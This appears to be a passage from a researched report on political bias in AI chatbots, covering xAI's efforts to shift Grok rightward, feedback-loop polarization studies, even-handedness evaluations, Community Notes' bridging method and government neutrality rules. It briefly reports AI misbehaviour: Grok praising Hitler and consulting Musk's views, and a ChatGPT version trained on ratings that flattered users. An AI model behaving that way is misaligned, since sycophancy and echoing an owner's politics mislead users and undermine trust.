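Truth Search, which runs on Perplexity's technology, cited only a handful of outlets, all with a conservative bent and many of them irrelevant to the question. Its answers still placed it on the left in both quizzes. This could help opposed groups converge. If conservatives trust an answer more when it cites familiar outlets, they may accept much the same account that liberals get elsewhere.

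There is some demand for partisan chatbots. When He and colleagues offered people a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker, most liberals and most conservatives chose the one that shared their leaning. But those two chatbots were otherwise alike, whereas Arya competes with products from much richer companies. The political scientist Andrew Hall told Stanford GSB that a choice of political models would lower the stakes, because no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone. Hall also worried that people would pick an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

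### Attempts to move Grok to the right

Elon Musk presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots when xAI launched it in 2023, but it often gave answers he disliked. In July 2025 an X user asked it to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised a fix by morning. According to Brookings, the next day's version named low fertility rates instead. The *New York Times* put the same political questions to the May and July versions and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right.

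That month xAI also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised, blaming a change that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. Users then noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, and xAI rewrote the chatbot's instructions again.

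Brookings found that Grok had moved right on the Political Compass Test but still scored as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. More recent tests also conflict. In October 2026 the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol the Democrat in 97%. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers. But Grok had leaned left in the *Washington Post* test that Digital Trends reported in June.

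Forcing a choice exaggerates the difference users see. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. In the Princeton audit of real accounts, ChatGPT almost never endorsed a candidate.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller picture because it tested models on ordinary writing tasks. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, six models wrote essays, speeches and other texts in Swedish on 107 proposals. The researchers scored each model's average stance from −2 (against) to +2 (for). On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok 4.3 scored 1.22, while the other five averaged −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged 0.83. An AI model classified the texts, and the researchers had not finished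 checking its classifications by hand.

Even so, a user's request mattered more than the choice of model. Every model complied at least 97% of the time when the researchers asked for a text against a proposal, and 83% to 93% of the time when they asked for one in favour. People who want arguments for their side can therefore get them from almost any chatbot.

### Why clean changes are difficult

A company cannot easily adjust a model's overall politics. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compared 31 models with legislators, judges and voters. It found that a model's small overall leaning is usually the net result of extreme views on particular topics, some on the left and some on the right. Changing a model's answers on one topic may not affect its answers on others, which would explain why Grok's position shifted on one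 quiz and not on the other. A broad instruction, by contrast, also affects answers the company never meant to change, as xAI discovered in July 2025.

Some answers that count as left-wing are also based on evidence. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* criticises the *Washington Post* test for treating scepticism about tariffs as left-leaning, even though most Republicans shared it before Trump. To move such an answer to the right, a company would have to make the model play down economic research, and business customers who want accurate answers might object.

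xAI has also tried to change the reference material. Grok writes the articles in Grokipedia, xAI's rival to Wikipedia, although many of the first ones copied Wikipedia closely. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit articles directly, so it lacks the mix of opposing editors that seems to have improved Wikipedia's political coverage. Few people may ever choose to read it, but companies could train models on it, and Elbouanani and colleagues found that this can change which side's users a model favours.

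### How user feedback could drive models apart

Models could also drift apart without an owner like Musk. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. If liberals and conservatives prefer different chatbots, and each company trains its model on its own users' ratings, each model moves toward its users' views. The wider gap then makes each model's audience more one-sided, and the ratings from those audiences push the models further apart.

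The evidence of sorting comes from an earlier experiment by members of the same team. Its 1,884 American participants judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one, knowing that they would earn money for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The parties' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the later one, so the reward for accuracy did not remove the gap. Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. The published figures imply that about 65% did so when the systems had neutral labels and 77% when they had brand names.

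To use these results in a simulation, the researchers needed a rule for how people choose. They used a logit formula, which turns differences in appeal into probabilities. For two models, the chance of choosing the one closer to the user's politics is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2α*d*))

Political positions run from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The two models are assumed to be on opposite sides of the centre, each at distance *d* from it, and α is how strongly people care about political fit. Suppose the models are at −0.1 and +0.1 and α is 2. Then 2α*d* is 0.4 and *P* is 0.60, so 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives choose the left-leaning model, which matches the 20-point gap found in the later task. But the gap would be the same if the models were half as far apart and people cared twice as much, so the experiment alone isn't enough to determine α.

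Next, the researchers tested whether feedback changes models. They made pairs of identical copies of three open models and trained them on 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and 50 simulated users compared them. In each pair, one copy's users were 90% Democratic and the other's were 90% Republican. Users always preferred the available answer with the most support in their party, according to Pew's survey results. Training then made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

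On 160 new questions, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers 40.9% of the time, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats. When training left out a whole subject, such as economic policy, Qwen's copies still differed on about a third or more of the questions, but the other models' leanings carried over to the omitted subject less consistently.

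These figures depend heavily on how hard the researchers trained the copies. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral, and chance could explain much of that. In another test on a smaller Qwen model, two copies with the same mixed audience still differed on 3.8% of questions, compared with 31.9% when their audiences were separate.

In each of the simulation's 100 rounds, 5,000 users choose among four models, and each model then moves slightly toward the average opinion of its own users. A weaker pull draws every model back to the centre. In the main simulation, the models moved apart, and those that began slightly to the left or right nearly always stayed on that side. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that it no longer came from each model's own users, the separation largely disappeared.

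The worked example shows why a spiral is not inevitable. Typical liberals and conservatives in the simulation are at −0.4 and +0.4, so an audience that is 60% liberal averages −0.08. Its model is at −0.1, so the feedback pulls the model toward the centre. When α is 4, about 69% of liberals choose the left-leaning model, its audience averages about −0.15, and the model drifts away from the centre. The equations imply that, at the main simulation's other settings, models separate only if α is above about 3. Törnberg and colleagues used 4, the highest of the four values they derived from the experiment; the others were about 2 or lower. A habit of returning to the same chatbot makes separation easier, however, and they found plausible cases both with and without a spiral.

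### How companies really use feedback

Companies sometimes train models on users' ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then said it would rely less on short-term feedback, according to *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. Ratings can therefore change a model, but this one learned to agree with each user rather than adopt the average politics of all its users.

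Törnberg and colleagues tested this other route by giving models each simulated user's party during training. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to roughly a fifth of new questions, while Qwen's answers hardly differed by party. People have less reason to leave for a rival when a chatbot tailors its answers to them, so ChatGPT could keep both parties as customers while no longer giving them the same advice.

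Companies also train models on their own guidelines. AiNews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness* describes how Anthropic uses instructions and rewards for character traits to keep Claude from favouring a side. If such guidelines strongly influence Claude, a mostly Democratic audience would have little effect on it. Outsiders cannot check how strong this influence is, because companies disclose little about how they combine feedback with other training.

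The audiences in the training experiment were also far more one-sided than ChatGPT's appears to be. If ChatGPT's users are as evenly divided as the familiarity figures suggest, its feedback already comes from both parties. A spiral is more plausible for smaller chatbots such as Grok and Claude. Real users may also reward agreement less than the simulated ones did, since balanced answers scored well with Stray and colleagues' participants.

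### Different chatbots for different countries

The sharpest separation today is between countries, and governments and companies have caused more of it than users have. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and Chinese rules in force since 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's own app avoids discussing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, which ChatGPT will describe. Chinese and American users can get different accounts of the same event even if they didn't choose a chatbot for its politics.

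People who use the same product can also get different answers depending on their language, as Russian and English speakers did when they asked Google's chatbot about Vladimir Putin. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes related research in which models' answers were more individualistic in English and more focused on relationships in Chinese.

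But a model's home country does not determine its answers. Chupilkin (2026) asked models to evaluate identical policies and varied which foreign country endorsed them. In one version, DeepSeek rated policies much lower when China or Russia endorsed them. Its training text may include much Western writing that treats such endorsements as a warning sign. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) recommends that auditors separate bias in the training data from restrictions that developers add later. A Chinese model could refuse to discuss Tiananmen and still share many of its American rivals' assumptions.

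The Swedish results are consistent with this. The models' positions on Swedish politics varied more by company than by country. China's DeepSeek, France's Mistral and the American models Claude and Gemini took similar positions. ChatGPT differed mainly because it was more often neutral. The one model that took substantively different positions was Grok, which is also American.

Chatbots from rival companies can also make the same odd recommendation. In a study of Japan's 2026 election, Miyazaki and Hall found that five models from three companies all steered left-leaning voters to the Japanese Communist Party, even though there were other left-leaning parties. They traced this to the web pages the models could read. Major Japanese news outlets block AI systems, while the Communist Party's site is unusually open. If a left-leaning voter had checked one company's chatbot against another's,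 the second would probably have recommended the same party.

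## What developers and governments can do

Some measures aim to stop chatbots from driving groups apart, and others to stop people from depending too heavily on one source. These aims can conflict. Giving everyone the same answer limits division but makes a mistake in that answer more damaging, while a wider choice of chatbots does the reverse. Researchers have tested very few of these measures for their effect on disagreement between groups. Most studies measure what chatbots write, or whether people approve of it.

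### Less tailoring and less flattery

The simplest way to limit personalization is to switch off memory for political questions. This would probably achieve little, because memory shifted ChatGPT's answers only slightly in the Princeton audit. The user's wording, language and earlier messages in the same chat would also still affect the answers.

Sarah Cen, who worked on an MIT study of chatbots' election answers, recommends that a chatbot start with a fairly generic answer and let the user's follow-up questions shape the rest, according to Fortune (2025). Everyone would then see much the same opening. But audits found the most tailoring in long conversations, so the benefit might disappear after a few messages. Nobody has tested whether this approach affects the gap between groups' opinions.

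Developers can also train against sycophancy by giving low scores to answers that agree with the user without good reason. Some indirect evidence suggests this could narrow the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who had leaned in opposite directions converged less when the chatbot was instructed to be more agreeable, so making it less agreeable might help them converge more. However, they did not compare political parties. Removing praise would not be enough, because one-sided facts also made opinions more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. A company that overcorrected could also lose users' trust.

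### Even-handed answers and how companies test for them

A chatbot can also set out the main positions fairly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and make the best case for most views if asked. Stray and colleagues found that people on both sides approved of answers with a paragraph for each side, but nobody has tested whether such answers bring the two sides' opinions closer.

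To check whether Claude was even-handed, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same thing from opposing perspectives, such as an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and an argument for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model's two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. All these models have since been replaced.

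The comparison was not quite equal, because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their makers' standing instructions but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Using Claude to grade itself seems to have mattered less, since GPT-5 gave the same verdict as Claude 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two graders disagreed most about Llama. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

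A chatbot can score well without bringing people together. A model that wrote an equally forceful one-sided essay for each party would pass the main test. Anthropic measured separately how often answers acknowledged the other side, and the best model, Opus 4.1, did so only 46% of the time. Suppose users at 3 and 7 each ask for their own side's case and get answers of 0 and 10. Under the weighted-average formula from the first section, with a weight of 0.2 on the answers, they end up at 2.4 and 7.6, so the gap grows from 4 to 5.2 even though the chatbot treated both users identically.

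OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test closer to this problem. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it (a form of sycophancy), presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than earlier ones, and charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

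OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any political bias. Most ChatGPT answers, however, are not about politics. If one in a hundred were, the rate among political answers could be nearly 1%. OpenAI left web search out of its test, although many answers about elections depend on it.

An outside audit by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, produced a very different result. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The two results are compatible, because Forum AI counted several kinds of failure and asked only about the news. But they show how much a company's choice of test affects how neutral its product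 appears.

Anthropic released its test questions and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test on a newer model or with a different grader. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's estimate for everyday use because it comes from private conversations. Anthropic's test covers only single answers to short requests, mostly about American politics. Neither company measured whether users' opinions changed.

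### How Community Notes finds corrections that both sides accept

X's Community Notes leaves the judgment of fairness to people who disagree. Its software shows a note only if volunteers with opposing views find it helpful, an approach called bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the original method when the company was still Twitter. It predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

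predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The general intercept *μ* reflects how favourably people rate notes overall, and the user intercept *i*ᵤ reflects how generous this user is. The viewpoint factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on the same scale. Their product raises the predicted rating if they are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept *i*ₙ is the approval that remains after the model accounts for the other terms.

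The software infers people's viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without labels for who is liberal or conservative. In practice, negative numbers correspond to the left and positive numbers to the right.

The software fits the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. In the 2022 version, the penalty on intercepts was five times the penalty on viewpoint factors (0.15 against 0.03), so the model attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible. A note gets a high intercept only if people on both sides like it, because a shared viewpoint cannot explain that. Twitter showed a note publicly if its intercept was at least 0.40.

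For example, suppose *μ* is 0.4, all users are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and every left-leaning user is at −1 and every right-leaning user at +1. If these values stay fixed, the 2022 penalties give the following results for three notes with ten ratings each:

| Ratings | Note intercept *i*ₙ | Note's viewpoint *f*ₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the left and five from the right, all "helpful" | 0.59 | 0 | Yes |
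| Ten from the left, all "helpful" | 0.10 | −0.50 | No |
| Five "helpful" from the left, five "not helpful" from the right | 0.10 | −0.50 | No |

The model treats the note that only the left has rated exactly like the note that the right has rejected. For both, it predicts a rating of about 1 from a left-leaning user and 0 from a right-leaning one. Even a thousand more "helpful" ratings from the left would leave the second note's intercept at 0.10. A faction cannot get its note published by voting in large numbers, but it could try to imitate the other side's voting pattern. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that outsiders can reproduce the decisions from public code and data. They cannot reproduce a chatbot's answers this way.

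Wojcik and colleagues, all of whom worked at Twitter, came close to testing whether notes on misleading tweets narrow the gap in belief between Democrats and Republicans. They surveyed Twitter users in April 2022 and randomly chose who saw a note. Notes made people about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, and this effect did not differ significantly between the parties. If 60% of one party and 30% of the other believed a claim, a 26% reduction in each would leave about 44% and 22%, and the gap would fall from 30 points to 22. But Wojcik and colleagues did not report changes in the gap, and their survey may have missed a difference in the effect between the parties.

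There is better evidence that bridging finds notes with wide appeal. An earlier rule had selected notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. Democrats rated the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes selected by simpler rules, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful. In the April survey, however, close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful, compared with nearly 80% of Democrats.

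A single scale of viewpoints also misses some disagreements. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division that had little to do with left and right. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and major news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, a note that a liberal and a conservative both like may not bridge much disagreement if both trust the health agencies.

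The method also needs enough raters on each side. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published fewer notes in the smallest language communities, mainly because those notes received too few ratings. They cite research in 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, which found that the system left too much polarizing content without notes around elections, so bridging tends to fail on the posts that divide people most.

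### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, while human volunteers still decide which notes appear. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one of these systems for three months. It used a Grok model to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write 1,614 notes. The researchers compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Volunteers could see which notes came from AI.

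The table shows average ratings from 0 to 1, calculated from the study's published estimates.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Every group rated the AI notes at least as highly as the human ones, but left-leaning raters preferred them much more strongly than right-leaning raters, who saw hardly any difference. The gap between left and right therefore grew from 0.03 to 0.11. The AI cited Reuters and the BBC far more often than human writers did, which might explain the difference, although Li and Bakker did not test this.

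Raters considered the AI notes less argumentative and better sourced than human notes. But they more often said a note was unnecessary, partly because the AI sometimes corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims. A smaller share of AI notes reached the public (13%, compared with 18% of human notes). At the time, AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings.

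X's own AI writer produced 52% of the Community Notes shown on the platform in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI. They also report that the number of notes shown per day had grown by 86% since AI writers joined, so AI may have made up for some of the volunteers' work that Grok's instant answers seem to have displaced. On 42% of the posts with a published note, no human had proposed one.

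This creates a new dependence on a single source. The AI writer uses Grok models, including one that SpaceXAI trained to write notes people would find helpful. Another model deletes notes that seem unlikely to win approval. Both kinds of training reward agreement among raters, which is not the same as accuracy. A study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but those notes predate the AI writers. If Grok describes an event incorrectly, volunteers may catch the error, but they would need better information than the model and the sources it cites provide.

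A chatbot company could use bridging too, by having its chatbot draft several answers and choosing the one that opposed groups would rate best. AI mediators already do something similar for small groups. The company would have to predict the ratings, since nobody rates a private answer before the user sees it. It would also have to decide what the chatbot says when no draft appeals to both sides, whereas Community Notes can show nothing. Nobody has tested whether choosing a chatbot's answers this way would narrow the gap between groups.

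### Less dependence on one adviser

People can ask several chatbots the same question, and a search engine or news site could display the answers side by side. Comparing answers helps only if the chatbots make different mistakes, and their errors tend to be correlated. Comparison also takes effort. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, says in MIT News' *What AI chatbots are saying about the midterms* that people like getting a single answer from AI even if they don't say they trust it. He worries that voters who know little about politics will take that answer as definitive.

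A single chatbot could instead show where the evidence is weak or experts disagree. Such warnings must be specific to be useful. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a general caution that AI is not perfectly neutral hardly changed how much ChatGPT persuaded people. Misplaced doubt can also do harm. When the early 2023 version of ChatGPT said it was unsure about false headlines, people became more likely to believe them. Researchers have not tested whether comparing several chatbots or showing expert disagreement changes how much social groups disagree.

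Companies can also disclose their sources, as most chatbots now do when they search the web. In September 2026 NewsGuard tested whether these citations warn voters about partisan material. It asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that had recently appeared on 12 "pink slime" sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, which are partisan websites that pose as independent local news outlets. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), which quotes an article by NewsGuard's analysts, reports that the chatbots cited these sites in 48.2% of 168 answers and that only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

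The rate varied from 29.2% for Grok (7 answers) to 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 answers), but each chatbot gave only 24 answers. NewsGuard also chose subjects the sites had covered, so chatbots would probably cite them less often when answering ordinary questions about the election. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, and the analysts thought this might be because the left-leaning sites publish more. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so it benefits if companies decide they need them, but anyone can check whether a cited site is partisan.

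Search engines have similar problems. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that, in a test run with NewsGuard, chatbots failed less often than search results and cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates. But a search engine names each site before the user reads anything, while a chatbot combines several sites into one account.

Disclosing an AI system's sources could reduce dependence but also widen disagreement. A conservative who sees that an accurate answer relies on left-leaning outlets may discount it, while a liberal accepts it. Citing sources that each side trusts might prevent this. No study has compared the gap between groups with and without citations.

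Outside monitoring could reveal problems that companies miss or prefer not to publish. Berinsky and Chara Podimata lead an MIT project that tracks how popular chatbots answer questions about the 2026 midterms and where they get their information. An MIT programme helps fund it (MIT Political Science, *Prof. Adam Berinsky receives MITHIC funding*). In September the researchers told Hsu that it was too early to draw definite conclusions about bias or accuracy (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). Podimata wants similar studies for every future election. A permanent record would let users see when a company had changed its chatbot's answers, which they cannot do on their own.

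Such projects monitor chatbots, not voters. Podimata and colleagues also studied chatbots during the 2024 election and, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, hoped to explore the effects on users later. Monitoring could help test whether chatbots widen or narrow the gap between groups if researchers surveyed the same voters before and after a recorded change in a chatbot's answers.

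### Why no answer is completely neutral

All these measures assume that someone can tell what a fair answer looks like. In a 2025 position paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible and not always desirable. Developers have to choose training text, and any answer reflects choices about wording, which facts to mention and which positions are serious enough to include. An answer on abortion that gives two positions leaves out a third. Refusing to answer also has political effects, since it leaves people with what they already believed.

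Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways of approximating it, each with drawbacks. A model can refuse to answer, but that doesn't help the user. It can present a range of reasonable views, but someone must decide which views are reasonable. It can tell users about its bias, although DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that users on the other side would then find it less persuasive. A society can also have many chatbots with different leanings, so that no single one dominates.

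That last option could make the market more balanced while dividing users between rival AI systems. Researchers have tested how some of these approximations affect approval or perceived slant, but not whether they narrow the gap between groups.

The argument is strongest for questions of value. A chatbot can describe the dispute over abortion in many defensible ways, but it should not give equal weight to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism. Many political questions, such as whether a tariff is worth its cost to consumers, involve both fact and value. Stray and colleagues ask whether people on each side approve of an answer, which avoids having to define neutrality. But both sides may approve of an answer because it is vague or because they share a mistaken belief.

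### What the law requires

In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. Models must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A company could therefore sell the government a slanted model if it disclosed the slant.

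Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) implemented the guidance in May. Sellers must supply basic documents about the model and give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of tests for political bias. They can cancel a contract if the seller refuses to fix a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

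Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for requiring agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable. The guidance also does not cover the chatbots that the public uses, which would change only if companies gave government and private customers the same model. A law requiring every chatbot to be neutral would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects private speech from government control.

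The European Union's AI Act covers products offered to the public, and since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that secretly pressured people into harmful decisions might break this rule, but one that described a tax proposal in slightly favourable terms almost certainly would not. The Act also imposes extra duties on systems intended to influence elections. General-purpose chatbots can influence voters without anyone intending it, so most of the problems in the audits fall outside both rules.

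In December 2025 Trump signed another order, which aims to limit state regulation of AI. It instructed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that would force a model to alter truthful answers. This could restrict states' attempts to set their own standards of fairness, but it leaves open who decides what is truthful. Nobody has tested how the American orders or the European ban affect disagreement between groups.

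### Whether official neutrality rules build trust

The case for such rules starts with evidence that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it favours the other party. If conservatives distrust chatbots more than liberals do, even accurate answers could create new disagreements. A public standard might reassure conservatives, especially if companies had to publish their tests. Developers can also respond to such a standard, since in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, instructing models to be neutral reduced the slant that people saw. Because the government is a large customer, it can obtain information that companies would not otherwise release.

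Critics reply that a government belongs to one side of the disputes it would referee. The 2025 order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. The later guidance drops that example, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observes that the guidance resembles the rules for any high-risk government contract. But people are more likely to have heard of the "woke AI" order than the guidance. When Anthropic published its even-handedness test in November 2025, Fortune (2025) presented it as a response to the administration's campaign. A liberal reader could reasonably wonder whether the company was measuring fairness or trying to please the president.

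DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment gives some support to this worry, since ChatGPT persuaded Democrats less after they had read about its supposed conservative slant and Altman's gift to Trump's inaugural fund. A certificate of neutrality issued by one party's administration might have a similar effect on supporters of the other party. Opinion can divide sharply over an institution that many people believe one party controls, as the Supreme Court's ratings show.

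The two arguments apply to different kinds of rule. A duty to publish test results, standing instructions and changes to a model gives everyone the same evidence without requiring officials to decide which answers are fair. Under a duty to avoid "ideological dogmas", officials have to make that decision, and the meaning of the phrase may change after each election. The American guidance tells developers to avoid such dogmas but does not require them to publish their tests, since sellers give their documents to the agency that buys the model. An experiment could compare the two kinds of rule by telling some people in each party that a chatbot had met a government neutrality standard, telling others that its developer had published its tests, and telling the rest nothing. It would then measure how far each party's opinions moved after the same conversation.
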